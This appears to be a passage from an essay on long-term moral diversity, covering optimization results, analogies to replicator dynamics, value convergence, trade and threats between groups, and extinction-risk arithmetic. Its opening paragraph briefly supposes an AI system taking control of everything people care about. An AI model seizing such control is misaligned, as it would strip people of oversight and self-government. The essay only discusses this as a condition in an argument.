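Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to a system of any size that meets its assumptions. One assumption is that a single optimizer controls everything people care about. A civilization of independent people with different aims doesn't meet that assumption unless some group or AI system takes control.

The replicator equation applies less well to moral views. Nobody has shown that they grow at fixed rates, as the types in that model do, and people can combine two views or change their minds without having descendants. For the same reason, comparing a lost moral view to an extinct Holstein line is only an analogy. Stoicism survived for centuries in books and later gained new followers, so a view with no living adherents can return if people are free to read about it.

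MacAskill argues that a free civilization could become uniform. If many beings each seek the best life for themselves and agree on what it is, they may all live the same way. Each chooses sensibly, like the farmers who plant the highest-yielding wheat, but they may all prefer a world with more variety. He calls variety a possible "moral public good", which people would have to coordinate to provide. This could happen without a central planner, but only if tastes converged much more than they have so far.

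### Keeping bad values and old conflicts

Preserving moral diversity could also preserve cruelty. A rule that protected every outlook in 1800 would have protected slaveholders. Supporters of diversity can reply that a society can keep a view available for study and debate while forbidding people to act on it. This answers the objection about slavery, but it doesn't settle who decides what to forbid, and a wrong decision could become permanent.

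Groups with different values can gain from trade. If one group cares only about distant galaxies and another only about Earth, each could get most of what it wants. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could wipe out these gains or make the outcome worse than if there were no trade. A group could threaten to create something that others find horrible unless they meet its demands, and it can demand more if the others care more about preventing it.

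Diversity also changes which kinds of disaster are likely. Ten fields with independent risks have a failure somewhere far more often than ten with a shared weakness, but they are safer because the other fields survive. For civilizations that could destroy one another, diversity may increase the danger. If each of 100 independent societies has a 0.1% chance per century of starting a war that kills everyone, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one does. A single world government with the same 0.1% risk would be far safer in that respect, but if it adopted terrible values, there would be no other society to do better.
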